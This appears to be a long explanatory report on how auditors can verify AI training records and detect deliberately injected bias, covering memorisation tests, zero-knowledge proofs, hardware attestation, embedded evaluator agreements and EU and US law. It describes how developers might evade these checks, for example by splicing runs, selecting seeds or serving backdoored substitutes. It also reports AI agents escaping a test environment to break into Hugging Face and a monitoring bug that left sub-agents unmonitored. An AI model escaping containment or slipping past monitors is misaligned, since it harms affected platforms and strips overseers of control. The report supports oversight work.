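Choi and colleagues use the term *proof-of-training-data* for any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor of what data produced a model. The procedure has to withstand a cheat who is willing to use more computing power than the original run, which is a stronger requirement than that of proof-of-learning. Their main contribution is a set of tests that take little computing power, which an auditor can run on every segment of training to decide which segments are worth replaying.

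The tests use a habit of neural networks. A model does slightly better on documents it has just processed than on similar ones it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. For each document, the auditor calculates:

memorisation = average error on unseen documents − error on this document

If the record is true, memorisation of a segment's documents should jump at the checkpoint that ends the segment. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the documents, and the whole procedure then adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training run.

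The researchers tried this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained in 18 segments on about 8.8 billion tokens, and simulated several kinds of cheating. In one test, they joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, which would let a developer hide the first half of the second run. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the checkpoints after it showed no sign of memorizing the documents used before it. When the researchers smoothed over a jump with invented intermediate checkpoints, those showed no sign of newly memorizing the documents they had supposedly been trained on. The tests also detected segments that had skipped as little as 5% of their documents.

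The memorisation test can't detect undisclosed extra data, the case that matters most for injected bias, because the auditor can't check for memory of documents they have never seen. But they can see that the weights moved further than expected. In the experiment, adding 50% more text of the same kind to a single segment, or 5% more of a different kind, produced a visible spike, and replaying the segment confirmed it. A developer could try to hide the spike by leaving out a similar amount of declared data, but the test for skipped documents might then catch the omission.

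Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. The smallest addition they tested was about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their largest model. The signal also appears to weaken near the end of training, when the algorithm makes smaller adjustments, and that is a natural time for someone to add a slant. But the signal got clearer in larger models, up to the largest Choi and colleagues tried, which had one billion weights.

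A bigger gap is that the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in post-training. There the model writes the answers it learns from, so the data needed to calculate a seed doesn't exist before training. A developer could still publish hashes of the attempts and scores as they arise, which would stop it from editing them afterwards, but wouldn't rule out a second, equally plausible history leading to the same weights. This gap matters because reinforcement learning is one of the easiest stages at which to teach a model to favour someone.

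Replaying training is also difficult in practice because the auditor needs the data, the code, the weights and suitable chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could disclose only hashes at first and supply the files later on a secure, disconnected cluster that both sides trust. An auditor without the right hardware could ask the developer to rerun a segment and save more checkpoints along the way. The auditor could then test those checkpoints and repeat the process until the remaining pieces are small enough to replay.

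### Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove it carried out a calculation correctly while keeping the inputs secret. In principle, a developer could publish hashes of its dataset and model weights, then prove, without giving the auditor any files, that training on that dataset produced those weights. Anyone could check the proof in moments.

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on such proofs of training as being at an early stage, and noted that developers generally made broad claims about their data that nobody could verify. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the training of a small image-recognition network one step at a time. Proving that a finished model produced a particular output is much easier. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) did this for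 large language models in *zkLLM*, and Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the proving time for a small one in *zkGPT*.

Hardware attestation relies on trust in a chip rather than on mathematics. As in a secure enclave, the chip signs a statement of which program it ran, and for training the statement would also include hashes of the data and of the weights before and after. If each stage must start from the weights hash that the previous stage ended with, an unrecorded stage shows up as a mismatch between hashes. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slows down a language model when it answers questions.

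| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of the training computation |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per training step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one output (Sun and colleagues) | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one output (Qu and colleagues) | GPT-2, with over 100 million weights | Under 25 seconds |
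| Protected mode when answering questions (Zhu and colleagues) | 70 billion weights | Under 7% for most typical queries |

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took 18,000 steps. Proving all of them at Abbaszadeh and colleagues' figure of 15 minutes a step would take about six months, and that figure is for a far smaller network that processed 16 images at a time. On these figures, zero-knowledge proofs remain much too slow for a commercial training run, although an auditor could already use them to spot-check a few of a model's answers.

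Attestation has low enough overhead to use at scale, but the low figure in the table comes from a single chip running inference. Training uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and the protection has to cover those exchanges too. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has used one of the known attacks on enclaves. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AAL-4, which relies partly on such checks, wasn't yet feasible.

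Another drawback of zero-knowledge proofs is that they hide the data from an auditor looking for bias. The developer can prove that its secret dataset satisfies a precise rule, such as containing no documents from a given list of websites, but it can't prove that the dataset contains nothing slanted, because nobody knows how to write that as a precise rule. To check for slant, an auditor would still have to read the data or run a search program over it.

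### Is the audited model the one users get?

A complete record of how one model was made doesn't help users if the company serves them a different one. An auditor who has the weights can calculate their hash and ask the company to show that its servers loaded a file with the same hash. An honest company may fail this test because companies often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash. The auditor should therefore treat compression as another recorded step and repeat it. The company may also run several versions at once and send each user to one of them. The system prompt and output filters need their own hashes.

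Servers can still misreport what they have loaded. Attestation would let each server produce a signed statement of what it is running, which users could in principle check with every answer. Without attestation, the auditor has to compare behaviour by sending the same prompts to their own copy of the model and to the public service, preferably from ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise as the auditor's.

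Auditors can't expect a finished model to give identical answers to the same question, because rounding affects it as well. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times, on settings that should always select the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server groups requests, and the size of the group changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. He then rewrote the calculations so that group size had no effect, and all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. A company that adopted this method could let an auditor check its answers word for word.

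Otherwise the auditor can collect many answers from each source and test whether the two sets plausibly come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The test doesn't show why they differed, and some of the companies may have compressed the model. It also compares ordinary answers, so it would probably miss a substitute model that differs only when a rare trigger appears.

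Replaying records would work better against a company that serves the audited model most of the time. The company would publish hashes of its prompts and answers as it goes, and the auditor would later pick conversations at random and rerun their prompts through the audited weights. Repeating a conversation takes almost no compute compared with repeating a segment of training. As with training segments, checking 300 conversations is enough if the company used a different model for 1% of them, but catching a rarer substitution would take many more. The auditor would be reading real users' conversations, so they would need either permission or a program that does the comparison without showing them the text.

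X continuously trains the network that ranks its feed, but the copy it published is frozen. If reviewers confirmed on a Monday that the two matched, they would have no grounds to say so by the end of the week. To keep confirming a match for a system like this, they would need either frequent checks or an automatic comparison that the company couldn't switch off.

### What a true record leaves open

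These methods can prove that a record is true, but not that the training it records was unbiased. Suppose an executive has staff write 1,000 conversations that praise the company's products. The developer hashes them with everything else, trains exactly as its record states and releases the resulting model. Every hash matches, every replay falls within the tolerance, and the chips sign every stage. The auditor has proved that the model users get was trained on those conversations, but won't know they are biased until somebody reads them.

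Reading the dataset is more valuable when its provenance is proven. If the auditor finds the conversations, the company can't claim that it left them out of the final run. If the auditor finds nothing, they at least know that nobody gave them a harmless substitute for the real dataset. But a hash can't show who asked for a document or why.

A developer could even slant a model without falsifying any training run. The formula for the seed lets the developer choose *r*, and different values produce slightly different models from the same data and code. A large company could afford to repeat a short stage of post-training 50 times with different values of *r*, then release the version that described the company most favorably. Its record of how it trained that version would be complete and accurate. An auditor would discover the selection only if the developer had also committed to the 49 runs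 it discarded.

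## The rights auditors need, and what contracts and laws give them

An auditor can learn about 49 discarded training runs only if the developer has to answer the auditor's questions. Auditors also need the developer's cooperation to read training data, query checkpoints and replay parts of a run. A contract with the developer or a law can require this cooperation.

### Seven rights

Suppose a company states that nobody trained its model to favour its owner. To test this, auditors need to choose where to look, examine what they find, ask people about it, run their own experiments and publish the result. A company that controls any of these steps may be able to make a false statement look true.

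Auditors therefore need to choose their own questions. A company could invite them to check only whether its model treats political parties evenly, and they could truthfully report that it does while missing that it recommends the owner's products. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This gives auditors something definite to test, but if the developer alone writes the claims, it also controls what gets tested. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem at AAL-3 by giving auditors authority to examine anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer should give evaluators working inside the company whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell them that reason.

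Auditors also need the original files, because whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out. A summary of the instructions for a grading model might mention accuracy and politeness but omit a line about the owner. Even an honest summary can't include what nobody at the company has noticed. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was a bug that left agents launched by other agents unmonitored, which a document describing the monitors would presumably not have mentioned.

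Auditors have to be able to question staff, because files may not show why somebody made a decision or that another file exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Privacy matters because an engineer is unlikely to describe an executive's improper order with a manager in the room. If the executive gave the order aloud, the engineer's account may be the only evidence.

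An auditor who can't run new tests can check only the developer's tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes confirming a developer's results from testing the same claims with different methods. Repeating a company's bias test could expose a scoring mistake, but if the test has no questions about the company's owner, repeating it won't reveal a slant towards the owner.

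METR faced this limit in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. They could read the agents' transcripts but couldn't directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data or query the model involved, so they couldn't rerun the agents with one instruction changed to see whether the agents would still have attacked.

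The same investigation shows why auditors need enough time. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days on site and stayed for six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. An auditor searching a large pretraining corpus for a planted slant could have far more to read.

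The timing of access matters as well as its duration. An auditor who arrives shortly before release may get only the final version of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also list unannounced assessments, timed by the evaluator, as an option. These would suit a search for injected bias, because a company that knows the date of an assessment can remove evidence beforehand.

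Auditors must also be able to publish without the company's approval. If the company can block a report, the public can't tell a suppressed finding from an audit that never took place. If it can also rewrite the conclusions, a published report that finds no problems is little more reliable than the company's own assurances.

Finally, auditors need the right to say publicly what the company refused to provide. Suppose they searched the example answers for favouritism and found none, but the company wouldn't show them the reward model. If their report omitted the refusal, every sentence in it would be accurate, but most readers would still assume the audit covered all of post-training.

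An auditor may hesitate to use these rights if the company can retaliate. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also wants evaluators to be able to talk to a company's board without going through management, which would be particularly useful if they suspected the chief executive.

### The developers' case for limits

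Developers accept that outsiders should check some of their work. OpenAI says outside assessment protects against "self-confirmation". Developers' objections are about how much outsiders should see, when they should see it, and who decides.

The Frontier Model Forum wants the depth of an assessment to depend on the risk. A targeted check of the developer's own results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model approaching a threshold might also need tests that use independent methods. Repeating every test takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible without revealing trade secrets or giving outsiders access to infrastructure that the company can't share securely. The Forum also points out that few outside organisations can do this work well, and that a company's own teams know its systems better.

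This is a reasonable way to ration scarce experts when the worry is whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since a weak model probably can't. It works badly for injected bias, because someone can slant a weak model about as easily as a strong one, and no level of capability is low enough to make users safe from it. The Forum's approach also lets the developer choose the time and depth of the assessment, even though its own leaders may be the suspects.

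Secrecy is a stronger argument. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows this information to evaluators, who give the public their conclusions and whatever evidence they can. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators are likely to come across secrets by accident. They suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away, supervising them, and restricting which companies they can work for afterwards. But supervision can interfere with the audit. Brundage and colleagues want the company to be unable to observe the tests, and an employee may not speak freely to an evaluator under escort.

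Some developers also worry that evaluators will uncover improprieties that damage the company's reputation or expose it to legal action. Audits for injected bias are meant to find such improprieties. Charnock and colleagues treat the developers' concern as manageable through agreed procedures for redaction and for court demands for the evaluators' material.

OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before they are made public. This is one of seven principles it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers, but it doesn't suit every finding. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, limits "security vulnerabilities" mainly to clearly defined flaws that attackers could soon exploit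 and that have a specific technical fix. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

A backdoor that strangers could trigger might belong in the first category. A model's tendency to praise its owner belongs in the second, because publishing it wouldn't help an attacker and each week of delay leaves users with slanted answers. Delay could also let a dishonest company retrain the model and dismiss the report as out of date. Some notice is still useful because it lets the company correct the auditors' mistakes. Auditors could protect themselves by recording hashes of the model and relevant files before giving notice.

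The two sides are closer on redaction than their public arguments suggest. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter accept that a company may remove material to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, provided the process has a time limit. The two sides still disagree about how broadly to interpret these grounds and who settles disputes over them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

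In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Their job would include checking that the company kept its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess "training pipelines and processes". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise about access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied their equipment. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting model internals. OpenAI published the general terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and the assessors have published some of their own terms.

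| Agreement | Subject | Access | People and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessment; Amodei's promise also covers safety practices, incidents and training | Employee-like, including internal tools | Six people, ongoing | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four claims about models subverting human control | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions, approved staff | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
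| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; later, a test of its monitors | Checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records from that run | Two assessments planned | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Editorial control, with redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
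| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's software | A team of interpretability researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic, its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The public could therefore get less detail about a finding from one of them than about the same finding from METR, and would need to know the terms to understand why. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

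OpenAI's list of the materials offered in its pilots covers what an audit of a pipeline needs, including source code, training data and checkpoints (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But each assessor gets only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what its assessment needs. Transluce, for example, has no general right to inspect training data. It can request more access during its stay, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

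Apollo's pilot comes closest to the training-run assessment Apollo proposed in July. Apollo will receive selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how OpenAI's staff intervened, all of which the proposal covers. METR has more freedom to choose its questions, but within a smaller area. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one training run and within agreed limits on access and resources.

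All five agreements are mainly about models that might misbehave against their developers' wishes, and none involves a search for a slant that the developer wanted. Apollo's first claim, that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, could be true even if a model had learned to praise its maker. Evaluators reading training data might still find a suspicious set of answers, and METR seems best placed to investigate it because of its wider access at Anthropic.

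Compared with ordinary employees, assessors in OpenAI's pilots are most restricted in questioning staff. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with people on a list that OpenAI approves. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. This rule would probably discourage an engineer who wanted to report a manager.

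OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Both descriptions can be true, since deep access to a few systems is still far less than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI may still fulfill that promise, since it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

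### Who controls the published report

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), and it described its right to redact them as narrow. The first big test came on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

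Under this arrangement, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can see where the gaps are but can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation.

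A finding of injected bias might be published in much the same form. Suppose METR found an instruction for a grading model to mark down criticism of Anthropic. The instruction would be non-public, and Anthropic could argue that it revealed how the company designs rewards. Under the November terms, METR could presumably report that training had favoured the company and that its report left out the best evidence. That would be damaging enough to make an honest company release the instruction or explain it. A company that denied everything could leave the public with two conflicting statements.

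Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

Apollo can also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But if an engineer says that an executive gave a spoken order to slant the model, there may be no document to find, and Apollo could then publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed an accusation against itself. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the audit's conclusions.

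Transluce's agreement has a different gap, which is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will examine at least one. If it found a slant in such a model, it could tell the public only if the slant also appeared in a released model. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions there. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, so this is a check on them, but it doesn't inform users. Transluce will also publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

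Charnock and colleagues propose a stricter standard. The developer would have only a narrowly defined right to redact, and the evaluator would mark every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the recommendations, and the developer would publish which ones it planned to adopt. Anthropic's terms with METR meet the second condition but seem to fail the first, because they let Anthropic remove anything non-public, which includes nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company.

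These rights also last only as long as the company wants them to. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. A contract could make it harder for the company to withdraw these rights, for example by requiring notice and a public explanation, but only a law can prevent the company from doing so.

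### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest legal powers considered here. Article 91 of the text adopted in 2024 lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation for a general-purpose model, a category that includes the models behind the leading chatbots. The Commission can also demand any further information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied with the act.

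The documentation should be useful to someone looking for injected bias. Annex XI requires developers to describe where their training data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how they checked it for identifiable biases. They must also record the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise. A developer that had rewarded praise for its owner would have to leave that out to keep it secret, and supplying incomplete or misleading information in response to a request is itself an offence.

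Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. For the evaluation, the Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the work.

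An outside auditor could therefore read a developer's code under this law only if the Commission opened an evaluation and chose that auditor. Article 92 doesn't mention training data. The Commission could probably request some of it as necessary information under Article 91, though a developer might dispute a demand for the whole dataset. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 74 explicitly gives national authorities access to the training datasets. The officials and experts must protect trade secrets, including source code, so even a successful investigation might not make the evidence public.

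A suspicion of political slant might not be enough to start one, because the slant would have to suggest a breach of the developer's duties or a sufficiently large risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet European requirements, includes harmful manipulation as a risk category. A hidden slant in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly fall under that category, but a preference for the owner's headphones probably wouldn't.

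A developer that refuses a request for documents or access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the 2024 text lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require an outside audit of general-purpose models. But the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate the models that pose the largest risks (Appendix 3.5). *AI Audits*, a memo from autumn 2025 that compares European and American rules, explains that these evaluators should have defined access and resources and be free from interference by the developer. Under Measure 7.4 of the code, the developer has to include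 any outside evaluations in its report on the model or explain why there are none.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code of practice, while xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security. Because the code concerns evaluations of the model, an evaluator could satisfy Appendix 3.5 without reading any training documents. The code gives outside evaluators no general right to training data or training code. The technical documentation it requires is for EU officials to review, as CIO Dive notes.

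### State laws in the United States

Early drafts of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 and provide "all materials reasonably necessary". That phrase could have covered training data and code if the auditor needed them. According to *AI Audits*, legislators removed the requirement on 2 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed.

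The final law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which might help an auditor find witnesses, though someone who reported an ordinary political slant might not qualify. The law gives outsiders no right to inspect training data or code. OpenAI's published framework under this law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The public can read there how the company says it operates, but the law doesn't require an independent auditor to check it.

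New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. One version of the bill required a yearly audit, a review of internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor. The next version dropped all three and relied on published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on further changes that brought it closer to California's law. Repeatable tests help an auditor check the finished model but don't give access to the training pipeline.

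Illinois, by contrast, has SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among current regulatory requirements. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to hire a third party each year to audit independently whether they have complied with that part of the law. The auditor may have to examine internal records, but the audit is about compliance with safety rules. A company could pass with a model that favoured its owner, unless this somehow counted as a catastrophic risk.

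Two state bills from 2025 show how a legislature could write the missing rights into law. Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668 would have given annual auditors everything reasonably necessary for their work and required developers to publish the audit report within 90 days. Developers could have redacted the report if they justified each redaction and kept an unredacted copy, open to inspection by the state's attorney general, for five years. This would have addressed a weakness in the METR and Transluce agreements by letting an official outside the company check whether redactions protected trade secrets or hid embarrassing findings. Both bills limited the audit to the developer's safety protocol and whether the developer was honest about that protocol.

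### The White House accord

The main commitment at federal level is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord under which six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord gives nobody a right to training data or code, and the companies' contracts with their auditors determine what the auditors can see.

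The September accord contained four commitments without dates. In early December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan reports that each company agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each should also aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance. An auditor hired at the end of December would have about a month before that meeting. METR's study of part of Anthropic's monitoring took three weeks, so the committee may have little outside evidence to consider.

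Companies also have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as an external audit. When Anthropic announced METR's ongoing access, it described its pledge under the accord as working with external "auditors or evaluators". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also presented its pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, though they include a six-week review of selected tests. An arrangement that left out training data and code could apparently qualify.

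American law gives inspectors much firmer rights in some older industries. Charnock and colleagues cite federal provisions for on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. A meat company can't choose which rooms an inspector can enter or end the inspector's access after six weeks.

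## What can be concluded when a developer withholds information

An AI company can usually decide what its auditors see. Auditors who don't get full access can still draw some conclusions, but these depend on how the company withheld information.

### Forms of withholding

Suppose auditors are again testing a company's claim that nobody trained its model to favour its owner. If the company refuses to cooperate at all, everyone at least knows what is missing, and the auditors still have the released model and whatever the company has published. If paired prompts show that the model favours the owner, that finding stands without the company's help. If the prompts show no favouritism, the auditors still can't safely conclude that nobody trained the model to favour the owner.

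A narrowed scope is easier to overlook, because readers may apply a finding about one stage of training to the whole model. Something similar may have happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, alleged that the company dictated the terms of METR and Redwood Research's inquiry and gave them data on a single week of the operation. According to the letter, researchers later discovered nearly 20,000 posts, and the operation may have been broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. If so, METR and Redwood could describe what the agents did that week, but not how far the operation spread.

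A company can also agree to every request but take months to fulfill them. By then it may have replaced the model, so the findings describe a version that few people still use. It may also have deleted old checkpoints to save space, and then nobody can establish when a slant appeared.

If the company chooses which files to show, auditors can vouch only for those files. Suppose they draw 2,000 conversations at random from a training set of 3.7 million and find no slant in any of them. The true share of slanted conversations is then probably below 0.15%, which could still mean about 5,500 conversations. If the company picked the 2,000, the auditors can't put any limit on the share, because the company could have left out every slanted one. This is easy to prevent if the company publishes a hash of the whole dataset before the auditors name the rows they want.

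Redaction happens after the auditors have seen the evidence. Their conclusion may be sound, but readers can't check it and would be wrong to assume that the report contains all the evidence for it.

False records do the most damage, because the auditors don't know that anything is missing. If they discover the fraud, they can still rely on evidence the company couldn't have altered, such as hashes it published before the audit, a cloud provider's bills or answers from the public service. They can no longer trust anything else they learned from the company, including records that happen to be genuine. At the two lower assurance levels, they would probably not notice the fraud.

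### Apollo Research and OpenAI

In November 2026 Apollo Research agreed to spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims about whether models subvert human control. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

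Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, defended OpenAI's safety record in general terms. The AI safety group Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that OpenAI was offering less than it had announced and that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

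The disagreement may depend on what Chen meant by "initial". Apollo's assessment has two stages, and the list of materials OpenAI published in November, which Mowshowitz quotes, was for the first. OpenAI may have meant to start with a small scope and expand it, but Meinke wrote that OpenAI treated the small part as the full scope. Outsiders would need the contract and the messages that followed it to tell who is right.

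If the scope stayed as Meinke describes it, Apollo could say whether that part of training had rewarded subversion in that model. It couldn't say whether the model's other training had taught the behaviour or removed it. It would have little basis for judging the other three claims, which concern strong tests, use inside OpenAI and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo's terms allow it to list the questions it couldn't assess, so a narrow audit needn't produce a misleading report. The headline that Apollo had assessed OpenAI could still mislead people who didn't read the list.

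As Chen points out, an evaluator that goes public during negotiations may describe an offer that is about to change. But an evaluator that waits until the final report may spend four months on work that can't answer the question, and it gives up one of its few ways to pressure a company that has no legal duty to grant access.

### METR and Anthropic

METR saw far more at Anthropic than Meinke says Apollo has so far seen at OpenAI, but it could publish only part of what it saw. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October, and that they held about 15 interviews. METR took no money, only free use of Anthropic's models. It received internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and unreleased models' test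 scores, as well as forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

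The main evidence left for readers is a combined score from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could conclude that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled its pace. METR's judgement also rests on evidence it can't show, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

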